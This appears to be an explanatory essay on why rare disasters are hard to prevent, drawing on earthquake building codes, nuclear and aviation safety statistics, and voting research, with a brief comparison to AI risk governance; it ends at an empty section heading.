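# Preventing Rare Disasters: What Earthquake Preparedness, Aviation and Nuclear Safety Suggest for AI

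## What prevention and reaction mean, and why rare disasters are hard to learn from

Some hazards can kill thousands of people or wreck a regional economy, but strike any one place so rarely that most officials who guard against them retire without having seen one. Examples include a great earthquake on a particular fault and a nuclear reactor meltdown. Engineers, economists and political scientists have studied why some societies spend steadily on preventing these disasters while others wait for them. Much of their work bears on what makes people keep paying to prevent something that almost never happens.

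Politics and psychology explain much of why rare disasters are hard to learn from. But the difficulty starts with the arithmetic of rare events, which would be a problem even for a diligent official with no election to win.

### Hazard, prevention and reaction

In terminology published in December 2016, a United Nations working group of government experts defines a hazard as a natural process or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption. The group's examples range from volcanoes and viruses to dam failures and factory explosions. Risk is how likely the harm is and how large it would be, so it depends on both the hazard and what is exposed to it. According to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Hazus Estimated Annualized Earthquake Losses for the United States* (2023), Los Angeles has a higher earthquake hazard than Memphis, but its buildings resist shaking better,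 which narrows the gap in risk. A rare catastrophic hazard is a source of very large harm that people should expect less than about once in a working lifetime in any one place or organisation.

Prevention means acting before a harmful event to make it less likely or less damaging, for example by writing a building code or inspecting an aircraft. The United Nations group uses "prevention" more narrowly, for measures that aim to avoid the harm completely, and calls measures that lessen it "mitigation". The two are hard to separate in practice, since the same steel frame may prevent all damage to a building in a moderate earthquake but only keep it standing long enough for people to get out in a severe one. The broad sense works better for comparing fields.

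Preparedness is the ability to cope once an event has begun or is about to, using stockpiles, evacuation plans and trained crews. People pay for it in advance, as they do for prevention, but stockpiled tents don't stop buildings from collapsing. Governments still need preparedness because some risk remains after every reasonable preventive measure.

Reaction is action taken in response to a harmful event. It includes both relief, such as rescue, medical care, shelter and money for victims, and new rules to prevent a repetition. A government can provide generous relief without changing any rules. When it does change them, the reaction is also a form of prevention. For example, a building code passed in the months after an earthquake is a response to that earthquake, but it may save people in the next one.

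### Expected annual loss

Economists and engineers compare rare disasters with ordinary budget items by calculating the expected annual loss, which is the probability of the disaster in a given year multiplied by the loss it would cause. If geologists estimate that an earthquake has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, and engineers estimate that it would cost $100 billion, the expected annual loss is $200 million. By this calculation, a measure that eliminated the risk would be worth up to $200 million a year, and one that halved the damage would be worth up to $100 million a year.

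A "500-year earthquake" has a 1-in-500 chance of happening in any given year, but many people mistake the phrase for a timetable. The probability of at least one in any 500-year period is about 63 per cent, and two could come within a decade.

FEMA and the US Geological Survey (USGS), which maps earthquake hazard, do the same multiplication for the whole country. They take eight levels of shaking, from the level a site should expect once in 100 years to the level it should expect once in 2,500. For each level, they estimate the losses to buildings and multiply by the yearly frequency, then add up the results. The 2023 estimate was $14.7 billion a year, including $9.6 billion in California. These figures include building contents and interrupted business but leave out roads, power lines, critical facilities and wider economic damage, so the full cost would be higher.

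Earthquake losses vary so much that no actual year looks like the average. In 2015, the USGS paper *Estimating annualized earthquake losses for the conterminous United States* put the long-run average at a few billion dollars a year, but a single earthquake could easily cost many tens of billions. The 2011 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, cost about $220 billion according to FEMA, fifteen times the current American yearly average. Losses in most years are far below the average, and officials set their budgets in those years.

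The chance that the $100 billion earthquake does not occur is (1 − 1/500)⁴, or 0.992, over a four-year term of office and 0.94 over a thirty-year career. An agency that spent the full $200 million every year would spend $6 billion over such a career, and in about 94 careers out of 100 there would be no such earthquake to test whether the money had done any good. The calculation simplifies by treating each year as independent, whereas FEMA notes that one large earthquake may change the odds of another. A better model would change these figures slightly, but most office-holders would still not experience the earthquake while in office.

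### How little a clean record proves

A long spell without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. It may lead people to suspect that experts exaggerated the danger, and sometimes the experts did. By a simple rule that medical statisticians use, if none of *n* patients suffers a certain complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The rule comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) brought it to the attention of surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

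If every operation carries the same unknown risk *p*, and the operations do not affect one another, the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5 per cent, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the solution is close to 3/*n* once *n* passes about 30. Even at *n* = 20, 3/*n* gives 15 per cent, compared with an exact figure of 14 per cent.

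Eypasch applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes was 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest, a thirtyfold difference even though every series had recorded zero cases.

Nuclear power is a harder case. The United States had 94 operating commercial reactors in August 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026). Core damage means that a reactor's fuel overheats and begins to break down. If each reactor suffered it an average of once in 10,000 years of operation, the whole fleet would have about one such accident a century. Someone who regulated all 94 for thirty years would have about a three-in-four chance of never seeing one.

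If the fleet completes ten years without core damage, it accumulates 940 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and the upper bound is 3/940, or about 1 in 313. A clean decade therefore cannot rule out a rate thirty times the assumed one. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reactor-years, or 319 years for 94 reactors. A clean decade has a 91 per cent chance of occurring if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and still has a 39 per cent chance if the rate is ten times higher.

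The real American record since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 covers 46 years rather than ten. With very roughly 100 reactors, that would bring the bound to about 1 in 1,500, although starting the count just after an accident makes the record look better than it is.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a benchmark and did not come from counting accidents. In *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, Callan (1997) describes its history to the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator whose staff he then led. An advisory committee proposed it in 1987, and the commission approved it in June 1990 as a secondary objective for preventing accidents. NRC staff compared it with frequencies that engineers calculate by probabilistic risk analysis. The engineers list the chains of failures that could end in core damage, such as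 a lost power line followed by a backup generator that will not start. They give each failure a probability, drawn where possible from the records of similar parts, and multiply the probabilities along each chain.

The method produces an estimate when there is too little experience to provide one, but the estimate may not be reliable. In a vote that the NRC (2000) published, one commissioner wrote that subtle changes in assumptions could shift calculated core-damage frequencies, and worried that if people treated the benchmark as a limit, they would adjust their models until the results met it.

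A weakness of Hanley's rule is that it gives the highest rate compatible with the record rather than the most likely one. For one reactor that has run for thirty years without an accident, the upper bound is roughly 1 in 10 per year. Engineers would not believe that figure, because they also know the design and the history of similar plants. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for including such knowledge in the estimate as an "informative prior". They add that a cautious bound can backfire when it is used to make decisions. For instance, an agency that ranked hazards by their upper bounds might spend most of its budget on the newest one merely because it had the shortest record.

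Their advice is sound, but it shifts the argument to the choice of prior. When the data contain no events, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so two experts who disagreed about a hazard before a quiet decade will mostly still disagree after it.

### Three fields and their institutions

Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year worldwide, and in most years a handful end in fatal accidents. Less serious events, such as an engine failing in flight or two aircraft passing too close, are far more common. Many are near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not because of chance or a last safeguard. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, licenses airlines and pilots, and runs air traffic control. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It can recommend changes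 but cannot order them, and it does not assign legal blame. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member states are expected to write into national law.

**Nuclear power.** Three accidents dominate the industry's history: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. According to the NRC, 21 parent companies operate the 94 American reactors, which have about 80 different designs, so a year without problems at one plant is only partial evidence that another is safe. The NRC licenses and inspects the plants. It also investigates most of their problems, since the country has no nuclear counterpart to the NTSB. The operating companies also inspect one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards and sends review teams to countries that invite them, but it has no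 power to shut down a plant.

**Earthquakes.** The United States had 28 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in the decade before FEMA's 2023 study, but a particular fault may go centuries between large ruptures. The New Madrid seismic zone, which threatens Memphis, last produced great earthquakes in the winter of 1811–12. How much harm an earthquake does depends on the people who own, design and build the structures near the fault. In the United States, states and cities, rather than a single national regulator, adopt and enforce the building codes these people must follow. After an earthquake, USGS scientists study the shaking, and engineers from government, universities and private firms examine the buildings that failed.

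Aviation therefore has many small events to learn from, nuclear power has few, and a given fault gives almost no sign of when a large rupture will come. If a type of failure occurred on none of a year's 30 million flights, the rule of three would already put its rate below about 1 in 10 million. The American reactor fleet needs three centuries to test its benchmark in the same way. A fault would have to go 1,500 years without rupturing before that record alone could support the claim that it ruptures no more than once in 500 years, although geologists can shorten the wait by digging for traces of earlier ruptures.

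The comparison with artificial intelligence has become more urgent in 2026 because, after a run of incidents that did limited harm, developers and governments must judge the chance of something much worse from a record only a few years long. They must also do so with younger institutions than those in nuclear power and aviation. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the Centre for Future Generations think tank, Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in those two industries, whereas AI companies have mainly governed themselves.

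## Why preventing a disaster earns little credit

Even an official who understands the odds may have personal reasons to neglect prevention. Successful prevention leaves little to see. If a strengthened bridge survives an earthquake, nobody sees the collapse that would otherwise have happened. The benefit is also likely to arrive after the official who funded the work has left office. The usual argument is that if voters reward only what they can see and trace to someone on the ballot, an official seeking re-election will spend less on prevention than would benefit the public.

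Each premise is open to doubt. Voters might value protection they never see working, and a party might care about its reputation beyond the next election. The conclusion also assumes that officials know what voters want.

### A programme that outlasts the official

Suppose a programme costs $20 million and would avoid a $100 million loss if a certain disaster struck. If the disaster has a 2 per cent chance of striking each year, the expected saving is $2 million a year. The expected savings match the cost after ten years and reach five times the cost after 50. But an official who approves the programme at the start of a four-year term is accountable for the full $20 million, while the expected savings by the next election are only $8 million. In about 92 out of 100 such terms, the disaster does not occur, and the official has spent $20 million with no visible benefit.

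These sums somewhat overstate the value of prevention, because they count a dollar saved in 50 years as equal to a dollar today. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, the 50-year saving falls to about $43 million, which is still twice the cost. If the programme also lost 6 per cent of its effect each year, the saving would drop to just under $20 million, less than the cost, and an official would be right to reject it. Short terms of office can therefore lead officials to neglect good programmes, but some of the programmes they reject are not worth funding.

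### What voters did in 3,141 counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested the argument on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They collected data on votes, disaster damage and federal spending for the country's 3,141 counties, excluding Alaska, which does not report votes by county. They used official programme descriptions to classify spending as relief or preparedness. Relief included compensation for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood-control works, hazard mitigation grants and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

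Counties that receive a lot of relief may differ in many other ways from those that receive none, so Healy and Malhotra included county and year fixed effects. The county effects remove anything constant about a place, such as its position on a flood plain or a long-standing party loyalty, and the year effects remove anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. They could then test whether a county that received more relief than was usual for it in the three years before an election also voted more than usual for the president's party. They also controlled for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote in the county.

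Voters rewarded relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. For preparedness spending, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was also precise enough to make a large reward unlikely. The standard error implies that, even at the top of the 95 per cent range, preparedness would have earned only about 15 per cent as much as the estimate for relief.

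The relief result may also have another explanation. Counties that had given the president's party more support at the previous election received more relief, about 1.8 per cent more for each percentage point of the vote. Healy and Malhotra controlled for that earlier vote, but much the same pattern would appear if the White House sent money to places already moving towards the president's party. Voters also don't always reward relief. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans and the Gulf Coast in 2005, the federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two elections. The researchers suggest that voters remembered the bungled rescue better than the money.

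### Why voters might treat the two differently

Healy and Malhotra considered five mechanisms. The one with most support, which they call collectiveness, is that voters may prefer a benefit of their own to one they share. Relief often reaches a person as a cheque, whereas a levee protects everyone behind it. When the researchers split relief by recipient, they found that payments to individuals won votes but collective relief, such as debris clearance, did not. Cleared roads are easy to see, so visibility alone cannot explain what voters reward. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so it is unknown whether voters would reward prevention paid for in that way.

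Voters may also fail to notice preparedness. Large projects earned no more credit than small ones, which suggests this isn't the main problem, since voters should be more likely to notice large projects. But Healy and Malhotra had no measure of news coverage, and a large drainage scheme can go unreported as easily as a small one.

One possible explanation, "temporal attribution", is that voters notice the benefit but credit the wrong administration because the project took years to finish. The researchers tested this by looking at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45 per cent of preparedness spending. These reduced later damage about as well as the rest and won no votes either. Another possible explanation is that voters are shortsighted. Relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which suggests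 that voters had not forgotten the earlier money. But this tests only memory, so voters may still discount future benefits.

The remaining possible explanation, and the closest to the popular argument, is that the benefits of prevention are harder to see. A family can see a relief payment in its bank account, but to value a levee it must imagine a flood that did not happen. Healy and Malhotra call this "counterfactual calculation" and report no test of it. Election returns would be a poor test because almost all preparedness spending requires voters to imagine a disaster in this way, which leaves little to compare.

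### Where the $15 comes from

The often-repeated claim that a dollar of preparedness saves $15 also comes from the 2009 study. To estimate the saving, Healy and Malhotra compared each county's damage during one election cycle with its preparedness spending in the previous two. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending was associated with about 0.105 per cent less damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so spending an extra $6.7 million, or 1 per cent, would save about $49.4 million in a single cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent.

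Because a levee keeps working, they then added the savings from later cycles. They assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent a year and that preparedness wears out at 6 per cent a year. Over a four-year cycle these compound to 17 and 26 per cent, so each cycle's savings are worth the previous cycle's divided by 1.17 × 1.26, or about 1.47. With their rounding, the savings across all cycles total $15.35.

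The figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 per cent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first-cycle saving, and that range leaves out any uncertainty about interest or wear. The researchers also measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, and treated changes in that logarithm as percentage changes. This approximation works for large sums, but preparedness spending was only a few dollars per person, and for such small amounts it tends to overstate the saving.

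They also acknowledge that the $15 is an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it funded the most urgent ones first, the next project would save less. The next dollar could still be worth spending even if it saved far less than $15, and the evidence that voters ignored preparedness does not depend on the exact return.

### Whether voters are really indifferent

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that we cannot tell what voters wanted from what they rewarded at elections. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether government should give priority to prevention or relief. Prevention was the choice of 69 per cent, and relief of 20 per cent. Even among Republicans and people who distrusted government, a majority chose prevention. A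 second survey in 2023, after concern about Covid had receded, gave similar results.

They also asked how likely people were to vote for imaginary governors who had or had not increased spending on prevention or relief. The descriptions of governors who spent more mentioned higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Extra spending on prevention raised support 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 for relief.

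It is easier to support prevention in general than a specific proposal. Gilens and colleagues therefore looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 per cent of the 11 legislative referendums, compared with 75 per cent of legislative referendums on all subjects. That supports their case, but with so few referendums, one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73 per cent. Some of the votes also followed a recent disaster, when support may have been unusually high.

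Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave preparedness 48 per cent. The federal government's share for preparedness in Healy and Malhotra's data was about 6 per cent. People given two options may tend towards an even split, but that tendency would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

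Surprisingly, people who reported being affected by a disaster, or who lived in counties with heavy damage or many injuries, were not clearly more willing to pay for preparedness. This part of the study is correlational, because researchers can't assign disasters to people at random. Bechtel and Mannino also ran an experiment in which they told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who had not read this message allocated $44 million to preparedness on average, and those who had read it allocated about $5 million more. The message also said that preparedness is much cheaper than relief, so some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. In another experiment, support for a flood-control dam was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million.

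The most plausible reason that voters who like prevention did not reward it is that they seldom hear about it. The researchers told survey participants what each governor had spent, but real voters have to find out for themselves. Legislators may make this worse. According to Gilens and colleagues, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A policy brief on the same study, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want. A legislator with this belief has little reason to advertise a prevention project. Voters then never hear of it and don't reward it at the next election, which seems to confirm the legislator's belief.

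A small piece of evidence fits this account. In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra report that the change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000, when the president was a Democrat, was 1.9 points more favorable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. They could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained this, and they call the result only suggestive.

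No later study has overturned the 2009 finding using actual votes. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) lists several studies in which voters rewarded incumbents for relief money and visible leadership. Gilens and colleagues point out that studies of this kind did not measure prevention spending, so the finding on preparedness still rests largely on the original county data. Short was more confident in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), telling officials that a backlash was unlikely if the spending was not wasteful, had support from both parties and came with an explanation of the losses it would avoid, though those conditions are hard to meet for a new levee.

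### How careful voters can still discourage prevention

Better-informed voters might not solve the problem. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot observe politicians' motives. In the model's equilibrium, voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish one who spent more. Gilens and colleagues group the model with work on voters who suspect that officials will spend prevention money corruptly or inefficiently. On that reading, voters take a large prevention budget as a sign that the politician who proposed it may be corrupt or inefficient.

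*To Act or not to Act?* (Fishman and Klunover, 2020) focuses on what voters learn afterwards. Suppose an official knows how likely a flood is during her term, and voters judge her by whether her choice proved right. If she does nothing and the flood comes, she loses the election. If she builds a floodgate, she loses only if voters discover that there would have been no flood. Voters can see that the gate was needed if a little water gets past it, but if it blocks all the water, they can't tell whether there would have been a flood without it.

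If *r* is the chance that the truth comes out, she does best to build when the chance of a flood is above *r*/(1 + *r*). She therefore builds only for floods that are more likely than not if the truth always comes out (*r* = 1), and for any flood if it never does (*r* = 0). The disaster in the earlier example has about an 8 per cent chance of happening in a four-year term, so she would act to prevent it only if *r* were below roughly 8 per cent.

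This partly reverses the usual argument. An invisible benefit can protect an official, because nobody can prove that she wasted the money. She lacks that protection with earthquakes. Strengthening a school does not stop the ground from shaking, so after four years without an earthquake, everyone knows that the school has not yet needed its new frame. The model probably overstates how harshly voters would judge her, because its voters judge a single term with hindsight and give no credit for protection that will last for decades.

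Fishman and Klunover also find that voters can do worse by being more sophisticated. If competent officials act only on a real warning and uninformed ones act every time, action becomes a sign that an official is uninformed. Once voters look for this sign, both kinds of official make the same choice whatever the evidence. Swings in the vote after a disaster don't prove that voters are foolish. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2023) argues that a disaster gives people new information about an incumbent, which can change votes even if nobody blames the incumbent for the event.

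### The Year 2000 repairs

Before the year 2000, many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared failures in banking, electricity and transport, and the US Department of Commerce estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. The repairs prevented almost all of these failures. On 1 January 2000 there were only scattered and mostly minor faults, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

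The critics' best evidence was that Italy and Russia had few serious failures, although they had prepared later and spent much less. If the danger had been as great as the experts claimed, these countries should have suffered. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on networked computers and benefited from repairs that others had paid for, since they used software that foreign suppliers had already corrected for customers elsewhere.

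To settle the dispute, someone would have had to leave comparable systems unrepaired and watch what happened, and no large bank was willing to run its old payment software into January as an experiment. The record of the low-spending countries is fairly good evidence that the last and least urgent repairs made little difference. It is much weaker evidence about the early repairs to critical systems, because even a country with a small budget would make those repairs or receive them from its suppliers. The question of whether the money was wasted therefore had no single answer, and each side could support its view with a different part of the spending.

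### Managers and their bonuses

Pay can give company managers the same short horizon that elections give politicians. Suppose the $20 million programme protects a factory that earns $30 million a year, and its manager receives 5 per cent of each year's profit. Paying for the programme in one year cuts that year's bonus by $1 million, from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. The company's expected saving over four years is $8 million, of which the manager would receive $0.4 million.

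Even that overstates the manager's interest in prevention, because a bonus cannot fall below zero. If the disaster came, the company would lose $100 million, but the manager would lose only that year's $1.5 million bonus. With a 2 per cent chance of disaster each year, the manager's expected loss over four years is about $0.12 million, and the manager is being asked to give up $1 million to avoid it.

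This can happen even if neither the manager nor the official is careless or badly informed. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue more generally that too little care often results from rational calculation. A manager who expected to be dismissed or prosecuted after a disaster would have more at stake than the bonus, and a board that understands the hazard can order the work. Companies can also delay bonuses and cancel them if an accident happens. But in this example, even with a ten-year delay, the manager would have an 82 per cent chance of collecting the bonus before the disaster happened.

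## How earthquakes lead to new safety laws

The 1906 San Francisco earthquake and the fires that followed killed perhaps 3,000 people, but California passed no statewide law on earthquake-resistant building in response. In March 1933, a much smaller earthquake near Long Beach killed about 115, and within a month the state had taken charge of how school districts built public schools. According to *Living Where the Earth Shakes* (Wiley, 2000), a history of California's Seismic Safety Commission, the public did not see the 1906 disaster as a sign of continuing danger. By 1933, California had engineers who were ready to say that the danger continued, and they had already written much of what a law would need.

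### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained such moments with three "streams" that develop largely independently: problems that people want government to solve, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political climate. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join all three. Kingdon called the people who try to do this policy entrepreneurs. They often have a proposal first and then wait for a problem that suits it. A window may open after a sudden event or when a statistic such as the crime rate worsens.

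Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters since the 1990s, defines a focusing event as a rare, sudden and harmful event that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. Neither supporters nor critics of existing policy can prepare their case in advance, and critics can point to the damage as proof that the policy failed.

Even heavy news coverage of an earthquake can leave readers unaware that a different building code would have kept a building standing. In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland sorted the earthquake stories that the *New York Times* published between 1990 and 2002. Of the 135 connected with an actual earthquake, 53 per cent dealt with its size and 49 per cent with the damage, but only 16 per cent with ways of reducing future damage. The comparable figure for hurricanes was 4 per cent.

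An event is "focusing" because of its effect on the people who make policy. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that the dominant issues on the agenda changed after most of them. Interest groups sometimes mobilised too, depending on the event and on who already worked in the field.

A place on the agenda doesn't guarantee a law. In the conference draft *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) criticises his own earlier theory as too mechanical because it implied that a disaster shows people the real problem, which they then fix. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act before any official commission had investigated the attacks. The political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. Most of the aviation security measures that followed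 were also older ideas. On this view, a disaster mainly creates an opportunity to pass existing proposals, including some that have little to do with its causes.

Birkland acknowledges that nobody can tell how "focusing" an event was until its effects are known. If researchers apply the term only to disasters that changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas is true by definition. A better test is to compare what experts had proposed before a disaster with the laws that passed afterwards.

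### Long Beach and the Field Act

In June 1925 an earthquake killed 13 people in Santa Barbara, and the city soon added earthquake requirements to its building code. Palo Alto did the same, using an amendment that a leading seismologist and two Stanford engineers had drafted before the earthquake. In 1927 Pacific coast building officials published a model code with an optional chapter on earthquakes.

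Olson, in *Legislative Politics and Seismic Safety*, traces much of the later work to an insurance problem. Insurers had sold earthquake cover cheaply in southern California, but they raised their rates after their losses in 1925, and construction slumped. The state Chamber of Commerce wanted building to resume, so in 1928 it began work on a statewide code with about 100 volunteer experts. Structural engineers formed their own associations and in 1932 won a state law recognising their professional title.

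They faced strong resistance. In 1927 Henry Robinson, a bank president and a trustee of the California Institute of Technology, complained to the institute's head that two scientists were hurting property values with their "loose talk" of an approaching earthquake. He threatened to do what he could to stop "the whole seismological game".

The Long Beach earthquake struck just before six in the evening on 10 March 1933. It destroyed 70 schools and badly damaged 120 more, all of them nearly empty. A school official who examined the buildings afterwards estimated that at least 6,000 children would have died if it had struck during school hours.

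Don Field, a building contractor who represented Glendale in the state Assembly, asked the state architect's office for a general building code. D. C. Willett, an engineer there, told him the state could not enforce one. When a colleague suggested a law for schools alone, Willett borrowed a copy of the Dam Act of 1929, which California had passed after the St Francis Dam collapsed. The act gave the state power over the design and construction of dams, and the staff adapted it to schools in a few days. Willett thought people would accept rules to protect children in publicly funded buildings, though they would not spend their own money on other safety measures.

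Field introduced the bill on 23 March, and the Assembly passed it unanimously the same day. Architects, who would have to hire structural engineers, opposed it in the Senate, as did an official who wanted the education department to be in charge. Willett recalled that newspapers threatened to attack the architects in headlines, and that a prominent architect who had bitterly opposed the bill spoke in its favour the next morning. Field also agreed to a request from a man at a Hearst newspaper to make violations a felony. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 5 April, and the governor signed it on 10 April.

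The dates come from the legislative record, but the rest of the account relies largely on an interview Willett gave in 1957, and he may have remembered his own role as larger than it was. The Los Angeles Times' *How the deadly Long Beach earthquake in 1933 propelled California’s seismic safety* (2023) supports his description of public anger, attributing the speed of the law to panic and "voters' fury".

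Almost nothing in the Field Act was new. Its legal structure came from the Dam Act, and the state adopted the optional earthquake chapter of 1927 for its technical rules. Olson argues that California needed both the 1925 earthquake and the Long Beach earthquake to pass the Act. Without the first, he thinks, Long Beach would only have started the engineers organising, and California would not have had another damaging urban earthquake to act on until 1971.

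He admits that this is conjecture. The borrowed texts are good evidence that preparation mattered, but weaker evidence that it had to begin with an earthquake, since the legal template came from the response to a dam failure and Palo Alto's amendment came before the Santa Barbara earthquake. The disaster itself sped up the law's passage and created enough pressure to overcome the architects' opposition.

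California also passed the general law that Willett had thought unenforceable, the Riley Act of 1933. It required most new buildings to resist sideways forces and left enforcement to local building departments. Many were badly understaffed and did not enforce it at first, although enforcement later became normal. The other law passed after the same earthquake had its own engineers and inspectors, and it took effect much sooner.

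### How the schools held up

The California Seismic Safety Commission's *The Field Act and its Relative Effectiveness in Reducing Earthquake Damage* (2009) reviewed published reports on 15 major earthquakes since 1933. It looked only at places where the shaking had been strong, and compared Field Act schools with nearby buildings of similar age and construction, including private schools. The Field Act schools had substantially less damage, most of it to ceilings, light fittings and furniture. Very few had structural failures that could have killed anyone.

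The comparison with nearby buildings makes this fairly strong evidence. Counting children's deaths alone would prove little, because all but one of California's significant earthquakes since 1900 struck outside school hours, and the exception, in 1957, was small. However, the schools have not faced an earthquake as large as the one in 1906, and the commission is hardly neutral, since it has repeatedly opposed attempts to loosen the Act.

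The commission attributes the difference mainly to closer checking of school construction. Design standards for schools are now close to those for other buildings. But licensed structural engineers must check the plans of every school, an approved inspector must watch the construction continuously, and everyone from the architect to the contractor must report on compliance under penalty of perjury. For an ordinary building, a local inspector may visit only at certain stages of the work.

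### San Fernando and the fault-zone law

The next round of preparation in California began after the great Alaskan earthquake of 1964. Several hundred people, nearly all of them scientists and engineers, met in San Francisco to discuss what the earthquake meant for California. Stanley Scott, a policy analyst at the University of California, Berkeley, was one of three from public policy. Scott asked Karl Steinbrugge, a professor at Berkeley, to write a short study. In it, published in 1968, Steinbrugge argued that government could reduce earthquake losses by acting beforehand.

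A copy arrived by mail at the office of State Senator Alfred Alquist. His assistant Steve Larson, who screened the mail, had relatives who had lived through the 1906 earthquake. Larson was amazed to read that anything could be done, and called Steinbrugge. In April 1969 Alquist introduced a bill to create a regional committee on earthquake safety, which died in its first committee. He then proposed a temporary joint legislative committee to study the subject, and the legislature set it up that August. By the middle of 1970 it had five groups of expert advisers meeting every month.

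On 9 February 1971 an earthquake in the San Fernando Valley killed about 65 people, most of them at a hospital for veterans. The face of a large dam slid into its reservoir, and the authorities evacuated at least 75,000 people living below it. The joint committee and its advisers drafted bills quickly, and legislators, now eager to introduce them, put forward more than 35 in 1971 and 1972. The resulting laws covered hospital construction, evacuation plans for dams and the treatment of earthquakes in city plans.

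Alquist's proposals before and after the earthquake allow a rough comparison. In 1969 he could not get a regional committee past the first stage. In 1974 he proposed a permanent statewide commission. The legislature made it temporary, but the Senate approved it by 20 votes to 3 and the Assembly by 68 to 0. The earthquake was not the only change in those five years, since two official bodies had recommended a commission by 1974, though the governor had set up one of them in response to the earthquake.

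The Alquist-Priolo Act of 1972 required the state geologist to map zones along major faults. In these zones, the ground could tear apart beneath a building, and no ordinary foundation can withstand that. The law treats a fault at or near the surface as having been active in about the last 11,000 years unless someone proves otherwise, and the only remedy it permits is to build away from the fault (Testa, 2015).

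Later earthquakes have tested this law much less than the Field Act. The 1992 Landers earthquake broke the ground over a long distance, but mostly in thinly populated desert. The 1994 Northridge earthquake killed 57 people in and around Los Angeles, but its fault never broke the surface, so a setback from a mapped fault would have protected nobody. The law only addresses damage to buildings from the ground breaking beneath them, and shaking causes far more damage.

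### Japan's 1981 standard

Japan followed a similar sequence. Its Ministry of Construction began developing a new method of earthquake design in 1972 and had a draft by 1977. In June 1978 an earthquake off Miyagi prefecture damaged the city of Sendai, and in June 1981 the new standard took effect nationwide. It requires a building to come through moderate shaking with little damage, and not to collapse on the people inside in very strong shaking, even if it must be demolished afterward.

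The earthquake that struck Kobe in January 1995 killed more than 6,000 people. Buildings from before Japan's 1981 seismic standard collapsed far more often than newer ones. The same was true of wooden houses in the Noto peninsula earthquake of January 2024, and houses built after Japan tightened its rules for wooden joints in 2000 did better still. These comparisons probably overstate the effect of the standards somewhat, because the older houses had also had more time to rot. But age alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap.

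The standard was more than forty years old by the time of the Noto earthquake. Many of the houses that collapsed had been built before it and were still in place because it had never required their owners to strengthen or replace them. Japan had passed a separate law after the Kobe earthquake to encourage owners to inspect and strengthen older buildings.

### Laws without a recent local disaster

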